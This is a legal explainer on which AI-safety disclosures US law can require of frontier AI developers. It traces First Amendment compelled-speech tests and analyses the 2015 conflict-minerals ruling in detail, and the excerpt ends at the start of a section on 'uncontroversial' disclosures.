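# Which safety disclosures can US law require of frontier AI developers? Compelled speech after the 2015 conflict-minerals ruling

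## When can the government make a company speak?

Compelled speech is speech that the government orders a person or company to make. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech, limits such orders much as it limits censorship. These limits matter for any law that requires disclosure, such as ingredient lists on food or companies' annual reports, and they now matter for laws about artificial intelligence.

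Several of those laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes identify them by the computing power they use and sometimes by revenue. California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to publish a safety framework, meaning a written policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models, and to disclose how they assess and reduce those risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, an overview by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). These disclosures range from facts, such as whether a developer ran a certain test, to judgments about how dangerous a model might become. Whether a state may require them depends on free-speech law that judges developed mostly in cases about other products.

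The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. In the leading case, from 1943, the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The Court called the protection against compelled speech a "fixed star in our constitutional constellation". The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* quotes that phrase to support its point that courts generally disfavor compelled speech, at least outside commerce. Later decisions let a New Hampshire driver cover up the state motto on a license plate and struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked.

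Those cases involved belief and politics, but the right also covers facts. In *Hurley* (1995), a dispute over who could march in a Boston parade, the Supreme Court held that a speaker's freedom to choose the message covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid", and that business corporations have that freedom too. Judge Randolph relied on that passage in the 2015 conflict-minerals ruling, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, which held that the government could not make companies describe products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". So a state that orders a developer to post information about its models is regulating the developer's speech, even if the information is true.

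Under that principle alone, the mandatory ingredient list might be unconstitutional. It survives because courts treat commercial speech differently. The U.S. Supreme Court defined commercial speech in 1980 as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". Other decisions define it more narrowly, as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and courts still dispute the boundaries. The Court began to protect commercial speech only in 1976, mainly for the listener's sake, because people buy more wisely when they know more.

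If the Constitution protects advertising because it informs buyers, a seller who wants to keep a product fact from buyers cannot rely much on that protection. Justice Byron White drew this inference in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), calling an advertiser's interest in withholding any particular fact "minimal". Legal scholar Robert Post's *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015) likewise distinguishes the constitutional value of commercial speech from that of public discourse. On this view, a company objecting to a required line on its label has a much weaker claim than a citizen objecting to a compulsory pledge. But the argument covers only commercial speech, which may not include a company's published opinion about a public controversy.

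### The three tests

Judges first sort the required statement into a category and then apply that category's test, rather than simply weighing the company's interest against the government's.

| Test | What it covers | What a law needs in order to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most orders to say something in particular, outside commercial speech | A compelling government interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
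| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech about lawful activity that does not mislead | A substantial interest, a rule that directly advances it, and no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a legitimate interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

Courts start with strict scrutiny because an order to say a particular thing dictates the content of speech. The law must serve a "compelling" interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and be "narrowly tailored", meaning roughly that the state could not reach its goal in a way that interferes less with speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that laws rarely survive this test. One reason is that an imaginative lawyer can nearly always think of a less restrictive way to reach the same goal.

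A recent case about a restriction on speech shows how easily a law can fall into this category. California had forbidden employers to punish workers who stayed away from meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Tallman, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned that the law depended on the content of speech because it applied only when an employer discussed certain topics. The state argued that it was protecting a captive audience, but the court did not accept this as a compelling interest and kept the law on hold.

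Intermediate scrutiny is usually named after *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York*, the 1980 case behind the definition above. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage had eased. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected the advertisements because they were lawful and accurate. It found that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, since advertising raises demand. The regulator's other interest, fair electricity rates, was also substantial, but its link to advertising was too speculative. The Court struck down the ban because it failed the last element. The ban covered even advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might save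 energy, and the regulator had not shown that a more limited rule would be inadequate.

The justices suggested, as one milder rule, that the state might require advertisements to include information about the relative efficiency and expense of the service. They thus presented compelled speech as the gentler alternative in the case that gave commercial speech its main protection against censorship. Later decisions also relaxed the final element, so that "no more than necessary" now requires a reasonable fit between means and end rather than the least restrictive rule imaginable.

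### A lawyer's advertisement and a label on meat

The Supreme Court decided *Zauderer* five years later. In the spring of 1982, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and told women not to assume that it was too late to sue. Zauderer offered to work for a share of any winnings, promising, "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." More than 200 people inquired, and he filed suit for 106 women.

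Zauderer's advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might have to pay other costs of the lawsuit. Ohio's disciplinary authorities objected to this omission, and also to the advertisement's drawing and legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish Zauderer for an accurate drawing or truthful advice, because the rules against them suppressed speech without an adequate reason. But Ohio could reprimand him for omitting the costs, because that rule only required him to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his terms. Such a requirement is allowed as long as it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, though an unjustified or unduly burdensome one might still violate the First Amendment if it discouraged people from advertising.

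The relaxed test also eased the state's burden of proof. Ohio had not surveyed newspaper readers, and the majority thought it didn't need to, because the public often doesn't know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs". Nor did Ohio have to show that no other method would work. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, disagreed with this part, writing that the majority "greatly overstates the distinction between disclosure and suppression". He would have required the state to show that a disclosure directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. This is essentially the *Central Hudson* test, and the disagreement has never been fully resolved.

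*Zauderer* was about deception, and the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether the lenient test from that case also covers a seller who has misled nobody. The dispute concerned a 2013 Department of Agriculture rule that required meat labels to name the country where each stage of production took place. A label that might earlier have read "Product of the United States and Canada" would now read "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Livestock and meat-packing groups sued. They did not deny that the labels would be true, but argued that *Zauderer* applied only to the correction of misleading speech, so the department had to satisfy *Central Hudson*.

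In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Williams (2014), writing for the court, rejected the argument that *Zauderer*'s lenient test covers only disclosures that prevent deception. The language in *Zauderer* about preventing deception might have been a limit, or might only have described the facts of that case. But Justice White justified the test by pointing to a seller's weak interest in hiding facts about a product, and that interest is equally weak when nobody has been deceived. The court overruled its earlier decisions to the extent they had held otherwise.

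The department still needed an adequate reason, and Williams found one in a combination of three: Congress had required country-of-origin marks since 1890, shoppers showed interest in them, and they would help in an outbreak of food-borne illness. The evidence of shoppers' interest included surveys in which 71 to 73 percent said they would pay for the information. The department had warned that people overstate their willingness to pay, and Williams agreed, but he thought the surveys added something to the long history. Because he judged the government's combined interest substantial, he did not decide whether a lesser one would be enough.

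Under *Central Hudson*, courts commonly want evidence that a rule achieves its purpose. Williams reasoned that when the purpose is to inform buyers about a product, a sensible requirement to print the information plainly achieves it, so the government has less to prove. He added that the disclosure must concern the good or service on offer and must not be so burdensome that it amounts to a ban, like a disclaimer too long to fit on a business card. He also left open the possibility that a required statement could be true but too one-sided to qualify as factual and uncontroversial.

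Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In a separate opinion, he argued that an interest in giving consumers information cannot be enough to justify a disclosure law, because every such law gives someone information. Some customers might like to know, for example, whether a doctor has ever performed an abortion, or which party a shop's owners support. Kavanaugh accepted the origin-label requirement because such labels have a long tradition. A new kind of disclosure without that tradition would need another justification, probably health, safety or the prevention of deception.

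Judges continued to disagree about the scope of *Zauderer* after *American Meat Institute*. A year later, the conflict-minerals ruling limited *Zauderer*'s lenient test to advertising and labels at the point of sale. Judge Randolph noted that Justice White's opinion there had described the advertiser's interest in withholding facts "in his advertising". Other appeals courts apply the test more widely. A minority of judges would limit it to misleading speech, the only setting in which the Supreme Court has used it.

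### One rule under each test

Suppose a state is worried about fires from electric-bicycle batteries and requires every company that sells the batteries to print one line on the box stating whether the battery has passed a named fire test.

The state should win quickly under *Zauderer*. Whether the battery passed the test is a matter of fact, and nobody disputes what the test is. The required line describes the product being sold. Preventing fires is a legitimate interest, informing buyers is a reasonable way to pursue it, and printing the line costs little. The state probably wouldn't need a study of whether shoppers read boxes.

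If a judge applied *Central Hudson* instead, fire safety would clearly count as a substantial interest, but the state should expect to have to show that untested batteries catch fire more often, and that buyers who see the label choose differently or at least take more care. It would also have to justify the rule's breadth, for instance by explaining why it covers batteries sold only to bicycle factories, whose engineers already know the test results. A state with decent evidence and a well-drafted rule would probably win, but a state that had relied on common sense might lose.

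A requirement to print the same line would probably fail strict scrutiny. Saving lives is a compelling interest, so the state would meet the first part of the test. But the company's lawyers would point out that the state could ban untested batteries, publish the test results on its own website, or pay for a safety campaign. Each might prevent fires without making the company say anything. The state would have to show why none of them would be enough, and it is hard to see how it could.

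The label, the battery and the fires are the same each time and only the category changes, which is why so much of the dispute in real cases is over the category. In the climate-disclosure ruling of November 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws that require large companies to report on greenhouse gases and climate risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's summary, the judges treated a company's report of its own emissions, and of emissions from the energy it buys, as commercial speech, and let that duty stand under intermediate scrutiny. They did not treat reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, or on climate-related financial risk, as commercial speech. Those duties failed strict scrutiny, partly because the state could have encouraged voluntary reporting instead.

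The pattern has exceptions, especially under *Central Hudson*, where a law can be upheld or struck down. Courts also sometimes avoid choosing a test. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that drug-price information required by an Oregon law was commercial speech, but declined to decide whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applied. A court can do this when a law passes *Central Hudson*, the harder test, because it would then pass *Zauderer* too.

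### Early rulings, and who has to follow them

Courts make many of these decisions early in a lawsuit. A company that objects to a disclosure law usually does not want to comply for years while the case proceeds, because it cannot take back what it has published. So it asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the lawsuit continues. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and whether fairness and the public interest favor an injunction. In free-speech cases, a company that shows it is likely to win tends to satisfy the other factors too.

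The climate-disclosure ruling is a decision of this sort. In the Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Stempel (2026) accurately called it a partial victory for the business groups that sued, but neither side has finally won. Morrison Foerster point out that both can still bring evidence at trial. The trial judge must also decide whether the emissions law can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, California would probably be unable, for now, to enforce even the reporting duty that the appeals court let stand.

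Such rulings can still settle questions of law. *American Meat Institute* began with a trial judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction, and its reading of *Zauderer* became the law of the D.C. Circuit. The questions left open after an early ruling are mostly factual, such as how heavy a burden is or whether a disclosure does any good.

Which precedents a court must follow also depends on where it sits. Supreme Court decisions bind all US courts, but each of the thirteen federal appeals courts binds only itself and the trial courts beneath it. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal judges in California and eight other western states, and the D.C. Circuit's bind the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Within a circuit, a three-judge panel must normally follow earlier panels' decisions, but a larger group of the court's judges can overrule them, as the full D.C. Circuit did in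 the meat case.

A federal judge who hears a challenge to California's AI laws must therefore follow the Ninth Circuit and may find the conflict-minerals ruling unpersuasive. New York is in the Second Circuit, which extended *Zauderer* beyond deception in 2001 but has also held that consumer curiosity alone cannot justify a required disclosure. The D.C. Circuit would matter more directly if Congress acted, because companies often challenge federal agencies' rules in Washington. One bill before the House, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for AI training data.

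## What did the 2015 conflict-minerals ruling strike down, and what did it leave?

The dispute behind the conflict-minerals ruling began with a war in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which Judge Randolph describes in the D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015). Armed groups there paid for their fighting partly with gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. They extorted money from mine operators and ran some mines themselves. By Randolph's account, millions of people died, most of them civilians who starved or fell ill. Manufacturers used tantalum in phones and camera lenses, tin in plastics and car parts, and tungsten in power tools and golf clubs.

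Congress responded in 2010 with section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a statute mainly about banks and financial markets. Section 1502 ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US financial markets, to make companies investigate and disclose where their minerals came from, but it did not ban the minerals. The SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012), which contains the final rule, explains how disclosure was meant to work. It would draw public attention to companies' sources, companies would buy fewer minerals that funded the war, and the armed groups would lose income and feel pressure to stop fighting.

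### Three steps and a required phrase

The SEC adopted the rule in August 2012 by a 3–2 vote, and the first reports were due in 2014. Complying took a company up to three steps.

A company first had to work out whether the rule applied to it. The rule covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC and need any of the four conflict minerals to make a product or for the product to work. It also covers companies that hire someone else to make their products. The SEC made no exception for small quantities because manufacturers often use these minerals in tiny amounts, and it thought an exception would defeat the rule's purpose.

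A company covered by the rule then had to make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", a good-faith attempt to learn whether its minerals came from the DRC or one of nine neighboring countries. If it had no reason to think they did, or they came from scrap, it only had to report that result and briefly describe its inquiry on a short form, then post the same information on its website.

A company that knew or suspected that its minerals came from the region also had to exercise "due diligence", which meant tracing them back through its suppliers to the smelter or refinery and, if possible, to the mine. Unless the tracing showed that the minerals came from elsewhere or from scrap, the company had to file a longer conflict minerals report, with an independent audit, and post it online. If it could not rule out that a product's minerals had funded armed groups, it had to name the processing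 facilities and the country of origin, explain how it had looked for the mine, and describe the product as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

The SEC chose that phrase as a compromise. The statute, reprinted by the compliance association IARCP in *Dodd Frank Act Section 1502*, requires companies to describe products "that are not DRC conflict free", and defines "DRC conflict free" products as those containing no minerals that "directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups" in the region. But it does not specify what a company should write if it has traced a product's tin as far as it can and still does not know whether the product meets that definition. The SEC first proposed that such a company call its products "not 'DRC conflict free'". Tiffany objected that this could be false, since the products might in fact be conflict free.

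The SEC therefore changed "not" to "not been found to be". It considered the new wording accurate because a company that could not trace its minerals had not found them to be conflict free. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, a company in this position could write "DRC conflict undeterminable" instead. The SEC would not make that option permanent because companies might then prefer not to find out. It let companies add any explanation they liked, including the statutory definition, and drafted sample sentences.

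The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first to comply with the conflict-minerals rule, and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. According to a study that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2015, companies actually spent about $709 million and six million staff hours in one year. The SEC wrote that it could not readily quantify the "compelling social benefits" that Congress wanted from the rule.

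### The 2014 decision

The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, challenged the rule. A trial judge in Washington rejected all its claims in 2013. D.C. Circuit judges Randolph, Sentelle and Srinivasan decided the appeal in April 2014.

Most of that decision has nothing to do with speech. The manufacturers relied mainly on securities law and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. They argued that the SEC should have exempted small quantities, companies whose products are made by contractors, and companies whose minerals only "may" have come from the region from the tracing requirement. They also argued that the SEC had never determined whether the rule would work. All three judges rejected these arguments. Randolph wrote that it was hard to see how the SEC could have analyzed the benefits better. Congress had ordered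 it to write a disclosure rule, the effects would occur in the middle of an opaque war, and comparing dollars with lives would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison".

The free-speech claim was much narrower. It concerned only the requirement to describe products as not "DRC conflict free", and the panel split on it. Randolph and Sentelle held, as earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had, that *Zauderer*'s lenient test covers only disclosures that prevent deception. They then held that the requirement failed intermediate scrutiny. Srinivasan wanted to wait because the full court was about to consider the same question about *Zauderer* in the meat-label case, *American Meat Institute*.

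A few months later, the full court extended *Zauderer* to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception, and overruled this part of the panel's reasoning. The SEC and Amnesty International, a human-rights organization that had joined the case to defend the rule, asked the panel to reconsider. The panel agreed to rehear only the free-speech claim. On 18 August 2015, Randolph and Sentelle reached the same result on different grounds, and Srinivasan dissented.

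### Why a website report got a harder test

Randolph first considered where the required words would appear. *American Meat Institute* had not settled what kinds of speech *Zauderer* covers. He counted thirteen references to advertising in four pages of Justice White's *Zauderer* opinion. He also pointed to two later Supreme Court cases. In *Hurley*, the parade case, the Court described *Zauderer* as a decision about commercial advertising. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom grower objected to paying for generic mushroom advertisements, and the Court did not apply *Zauderer* because the lawyers in *Zauderer* had chosen to advertise.

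Randolph concluded from this that *Zauderer* reaches only advertising and product labels at the point of sale. Conflict-minerals statements appear in an SEC filing and on a company's website. The SEC had also acknowledged that the rule served a humanitarian purpose "quite different" from protecting investors, and its chair, Mary Jo White, had publicly questioned using securities law for such purposes. So *Zauderer*'s lenient test did not apply. Randolph did not decide whether the statements were commercial speech, because he thought the requirement failed intermediate scrutiny anyway.

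Srinivasan answered that no other court had limited *Zauderer* in this way. Justice White kept mentioning advertising because the case was about an advertisement, and he wrote of "commercial speech" in the same pages. White applied a lenient test because a seller has only a weak claim to keep product facts from buyers, and that reason applies to a website as much as to a label. The D.C. Circuit itself had treated corrective statements on a tobacco company's website as commercial speech in 2009.

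Srinivasan then argued that the majority's reading would apply stricter review to a less burdensome requirement. If the SEC had required manufacturers to print "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" on every box, Randolph's approach would treat the words as a point-of-sale label, and a court would review the requirement leniently. The SEC instead required the same words only once a year, on a web page with unlimited room for explanation. Almost any company would prefer that to labeling every box, yet the court applied a harder test.

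Randolph did not deny the anomaly but blamed it on *American Meat Institute*, which had extended *Zauderer* to labels that have nothing to do with deception. This does not quite answer the point because, as Srinivasan noted, the anomaly would remain even if the government's purpose were to prevent deception. A label on every product would still get lenient review, while a yearly web report would not.

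The mushroom case offers a better defense of Randolph's line, though Randolph did not develop it. A company that advertises has chosen to talk to buyers about its product, so the government is adding a fact to what the company already says, whereas a manufacturer that has never mentioned the Congo has said nothing on that subject to add to. But the meat sellers had not volunteered anything about where their animals were born either, and Randolph could only suggest that the full court may have seen labels as an "adjunct" of advertising. The dissent seems to have the stronger argument on this step, although the majority's view binds judges in the D.C. Circuit.

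### Why the phrase failed intermediate scrutiny

In 2015, the court adopted this part of the analysis from Randolph's 2014 opinion. He held that under *Central Hudson*, the government cannot show a reasonable fit between a rule and its purpose without evidence that less restrictive methods would fail.

As milder alternatives, the manufacturers had proposed letting companies describe their products in their own words, or having the government use the information companies submit to compile its own list of products linked to the war. The SEC and Amnesty International replied that these would work less well but offered no evidence. Randolph thought a single official list might even be more convenient and trustworthy for consumers. Letting companies add an explanation did not solve the problem, he reasoned, because almost anyone the government compels to speak can explain afterwards, and this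 reduces the harm without removing it.

The official list may have been harder to produce than Randolph supposed. Section 1502 also told the Department of Commerce to list the facilities that process conflict minerals. In September 2014 the department published a list of all known processors of the four metals, but said it could not tell which handled minerals that finance the war. Randolph mentioned this in 2015 as a reason to doubt that the law would work. The SEC, however, would have had companies' tracing reports to work from in compiling the official list.

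Srinivasan thought the rule fit its purpose well enough, because investors and consumers can compare reports more quickly when every company uses the same short phrase than when each writes a paragraph in its own words. He accepted the SEC's reasoning on this point, but the majority wanted proof. An agency might have supplied some of that proof by testing how readers understand a standard phrase compared with companies' own descriptions.

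### An unproven benefit

That ground was enough to decide the case, but Randolph added an alternative one because he thought the law of commercial speech was in "flux" and saw that other appeals courts read *Zauderer* more broadly. He would still strike the requirement down even if these statements were commercial speech and *American Meat Institute* governed them.

He accepted that easing the humanitarian crisis was a sufficient interest. The difficulty was whether disclosure would ease it. The SEC's case rested largely on statements by two senators and members of the executive branch, and on a United Nations resolution. Congress had held no hearings on the likely effect of section 1502 before passing it, and witnesses at later hearings disagreed. Press reports described Congolese miners who had lost their work because American buyers now avoided the whole country, and the manufacturers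 argued that some of these miners joined the rebels as a last resort. Randolph did not find that the law had failed, and he cited writers who thought it would help. He found that its benefit was "entirely unproven", and that this alone was enough to doom it. (The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had not yet studied the question; GAO later found that the rule had not reduced violence in the DRC.)

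This is in tension with two other things Randolph wrote. The year before, he had excused the SEC from measuring benefits because nobody could measure them. These positions are consistent because courts applying administrative law decide whether an agency acted reasonably on what it knew, while the First Amendment puts the burden of proof on the government. The same gap in the evidence therefore did not hurt the SEC on the administrative-law claim, but it was enough to lose the First Amendment claim.

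The other, more serious difficulty is that Randolph's alternative ground assumes *American Meat Institute* applies, yet demands proof that the disclosure will achieve its objective. He acknowledged in a footnote that *American Meat Institute* does not require this proof. Perhaps the two can be reconciled because the disclosures have different objectives. A label that tells shoppers where a cow was born informs them as soon as they read it, while a report meant to bring peace to the Congo depends on what investors, manufacturers, smelters, miners and militias do next. Randolph did not give this explanation, however, and a later court could read the passage more broadly or more narrowly.

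Srinivasan disputed the finding, arguing first that the majority had defined the goal too loosely. In his view, Congress wanted to promote peace specifically by cutting armed groups' income from minerals, and the majority's own evidence suggested this was working, because companies were avoiding the DRC and less mineral money was reaching it. If some miners then lost their jobs or took up arms, Congress could amend the law. He also argued that courts should judge a disclosure rule by what was reasonable when the government adopted it, because otherwise a law's constitutionality could change from year to year. Finally, he would have deferred to Congress and the executive on events in a foreign war, as the Supreme Court had done in 2010 even under a stricter test.

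A state legislature could not claim the same deference when it regulates technology companies within its borders, because it is not conducting foreign policy.

### "Blood on its hands"

In the best-known part of the ruling, Randolph held that the required "conflict free" wording was not "purely factual and uncontroversial." Amnesty International had argued that those words merely described the disclosure in *Zauderer* and were never meant as a test. Randolph showed some sympathy for this argument but considered himself bound by the full court's reading in *American Meat Institute*.

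Randolph argued, as he first had in 2014, that "products and minerals do not fight conflicts", so calling a phone "conflict free", or not, is a metaphor about moral responsibility for a war. A manufacturer might buy tin through a long chain of traders, some of whom pay off a militia. It might strongly condemn the war and still deny any guilt for it. The First Amendment lets the manufacturer express that view by staying silent, but the law, he wrote, compelled a company "to confess blood on its hands" by telling consumers that its products are ethically tainted.

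The phrase also applied to companies that did not know. Two SEC commissioners, Daniel Gallagher and Michael Piwowar, had objected that the rule made companies presume their own "guilt by association" unless they could prove otherwise, and Randolph cited them with approval. He also agreed with the manufacturers that forcing a company to condemn itself may well change behavior more effectively than government criticism, and that this effectiveness makes the requirement a worse intrusion on speech.

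The SEC's main defense was that "DRC conflict free" had a precise legal meaning, so the required phrase reported whether a company had found that its product met the definition. Randolph answered with an argument from the manufacturers' brief. If a definition were enough, a legislature could define "environmentally sustainable" or "fair trade" in technical terms and make companies announce that their products fell short of the definition, even if they strongly disagreed. The government could then force companies to use its preferred language in any public debate, as long as it defined the terms. The public would still give such phrases their ordinary meaning, even with a definition in the statute.

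Srinivasan agreed that the government could not redefine "peace" as "war" and then compel a company to use the word. He also agreed that a bare statement that a product is "environmentally unsustainable" would remain an opinion even if a statute defined the term by the amount of ozone the product releases. But he thought "DRC conflict free" was different. It appears in quotation marks, marking it as a technical term, in the middle of a long report about tracing minerals. A company may print the definition beside it and add that federal law requires the phrase. He argued that, in this context, the words mean only that the company could not rule out a link to armed groups.

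The manufacturers had called the phrase a "scarlet letter", after the badge worn for adultery in Hawthorne's novel. Srinivasan replied that the badge exposed a person's private life, while the phrase gave information about goods for sale. Courts let governments require companies to publish calorie counts and disclose that a product contains mercury, even though companies dislike doing so.

Both sides therefore believed that a statute cannot turn an opinion into a fact by defining it. They disagreed about how readers would understand "not conflict free" and how much the surrounding text matters. Randolph treated the phrase as a public accusation that might be repeated without its context, while Srinivasan treated it as one line in a dull corporate filing. Neither cited evidence of how investors or consumers understood it. If a company may explain the phrase in its report, Srinivasan's reading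 seems fair for anyone who opens the report. It is less convincing for a newspaper reader who sees only the phrase in a headline.

### The duties that nobody challenged

The 2015 ruling struck down only part of the conflict-minerals rule. The court held that the statute and the rule violate the First Amendment only "to the extent" that they require a company to say, to the SEC and on its website, that its products have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The holding did not cover the duties to inquire, trace and report.

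The D.C. Circuit struck down the required "conflict free" description but had no reason to consider whether the First Amendment lets the government require the rest of the report. At the 2014 hearing, the manufacturers' lawyer confirmed to the judges that the free-speech claim covered only that description, and the court recorded this in a footnote. In 2014 the court upheld only the SEC's power under the statute and the quality of its decision-making. It is therefore wrong, or at least misleading, to say that the court upheld the factual disclosures.

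The confusion appeared as early as the SEC's *Order Issuing Stay* (2014), which described the remainder of the rule as "upheld by the Court of Appeals". The court had upheld it against the administrative-law challenges, but had not decided whether it complied with the First Amendment. A lawyer defending a new disclosure law therefore cannot cite the ruling as a holding that requirements to disclose facts about origin and tracing are constitutional. At most, the lawyer can say that well-funded opponents attacked the rule on every ground they thought promising and did not raise this one.

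The ruling may not have struck down any part of the statute. Congress required "a description of the products" that are not conflict free. In 2014, Srinivasan read this as an order to list certain products, with no "magic words", and attributed the required phrase to the SEC. Randolph left the question open, writing that the statute survives intact if the phrase came only from the rule. In 2015, he noted that the SEC had not clarified this in its recent filings.

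### What the SEC did afterwards

The SEC had to act before the case was over, because the first reports were due on 2 June 2014, seven weeks after the first decision. On 29 April Higgins (2014), who directed the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, told companies to file on time but said they did not have to use any of the "conflict" labels. The manufacturers and two other business groups asked the SEC to suspend the whole rule, but on 2 May it suspended only the requirement to make the statements that the court had found unconstitutional.

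The 2015 ruling did not change this arrangement. In November 2015 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. The trial court entered its final judgment on 3 April 2017, setting aside the required phrase and sending the rule back to the SEC (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Issues Updated Statement on Conflict Minerals Rule*, 2017).

By then Piwowar, one of the two commissioners whose objection Randolph had cited, was the SEC's acting chair. On 7 April 2017 the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend action against a company that filed only the short form, even if the rule required it to trace its minerals and file a full report (reprinted in Randi Morrison, *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*, 2017). Piwowar went further, finding it "difficult to conceive of a circumstance" that would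 favor enforcing the report and audit requirements (National Law Review, *Conflict Minerals Report No Longer Required*, 2017).

| Duty | Result of the free-speech challenge | SEC staff's position, April 2014 | SEC staff's position, April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire into the minerals' country of origin and file the short form | Nobody challenged it | Companies must comply | Companies must comply |
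| Trace the minerals and file a conflict minerals report | Nobody challenged it | Companies must comply | No enforcement recommended |
| Obtain an independent audit of the report | Nobody challenged it | Necessary only if a company chooses to call a product "DRC conflict free" | No enforcement recommended |
| Describe products as "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | Unconstitutional | Not required | Not required |

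The 2017 statement relaxed much more than the court had struck down. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Statement Gives Partial Relief Under Conflict Minerals Rule* (2017), a company could in practice skip detailed tracing and the full report. The SEC staff cited uncertainty about what the commissioners would do with the rule after the court returned it. They did not claim that the First Amendment required the relief, and they wrote that their statement expressed no legal conclusion. The tracing and reporting duties therefore remained law, with little threat of enforcement. Companies still filed disclosures. GAO found that more of them filed in 2023, and that many could not determine where their minerals came from. Under the original rule, a company that still could not determine this after tracing would have had to use the phrase that the court struck down.

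### How far the reasoning reaches

The holding is narrow. Some of the court's reasoning is broader, but two of its arguments leave factual reports alone. The objection about "blood on its hands" is to the wording, so it would not apply to a plain list of countries and smelters. The argument that the government had milder alternatives depends on factual reports, because the government could not compile its own list of products unless companies kept submitting information.

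A company could also use the other two arguments to attack the factual reporting duties. Companies post their factual reports on the same web pages as the phrase the court struck down, so *Zauderer* would not cover those reports either. And when Randolph called the benefit unproven, he was discussing section 1502 as a whole. If nobody can show that the disclosure scheme helps the Congo, a required list of smelters is as hard to justify as the required phrase.

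A remark in the 2014 decision also suggests how Randolph might have ruled if the manufacturers had asked for more. Amnesty International had argued that courts should review the rule leniently because Congress has broad power over the securities industry. Randolph asked whether Congress could then make companies disclose in their annual reports the working conditions in their foreign factories or the political ideologies of their board members. He called both examples "obviously repugnant to the First Amendment". Working conditions are largely a matter of fact, so he evidently did not think that being factual was enough to make a disclosure requirement acceptable. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so it is not binding.

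Srinivasan started from the opposite premise, that nobody thinks ordinary duties to disclose facts about products raise a serious constitutional problem. He saw the origin of minerals as one more such fact. The majority mocked this as an argument that whatever exists must be right, but did not say those ordinary duties were invalid.

For federal courts in Washington, the ruling firmly establishes that *Zauderer* does not cover a report that a company must post on its website, away from any advertisement or point-of-sale label. It also establishes that the government may not make a company describe its own products in morally loaded terms just because a statute defines those terms, and that the government needs evidence that milder methods would not work. The finding that the benefit was speculative is part of an alternative ground. Courts usually treat alternative grounds as holdings, though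 a judge who dislikes one can more easily confine it to its facts.

If Congress made AI developers publish their test results online, a court in Washington hearing a challenge would therefore not apply *Zauderer*, even if every required statement were a plain fact. The government would need evidence that the law satisfied at least intermediate scrutiny, and the conflict-minerals ruling does not settle whether the law would meet that test.

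## When does a required statement stop being factual and uncontroversial?

*Zauderer*'s lenient test covers only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but Justice White did not explain what "uncontroversial" adds to "factual". In the conflict-minerals ruling, Judge Randolph reasoned that the word must add something. Judges have since given it at least four meanings, often more than one in the same opinion.

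| Meaning of "controversial" | The company's objection | A case that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed as fact | Nobody has established that the statement is true | Glyphosate warning (2023) |
| Politically divisive | The statement is true but puts us on one side of a political fight | Pregnancy-center notice (2018) |
| Morally accusing | The words make us condemn ourselves | "Conflict free" phrase (2015) |
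| Misleading though literally true | Each sentence is accurate, but readers will conclude something that isn't | Acrylamide warning (2025) |

### A true notice about abortion

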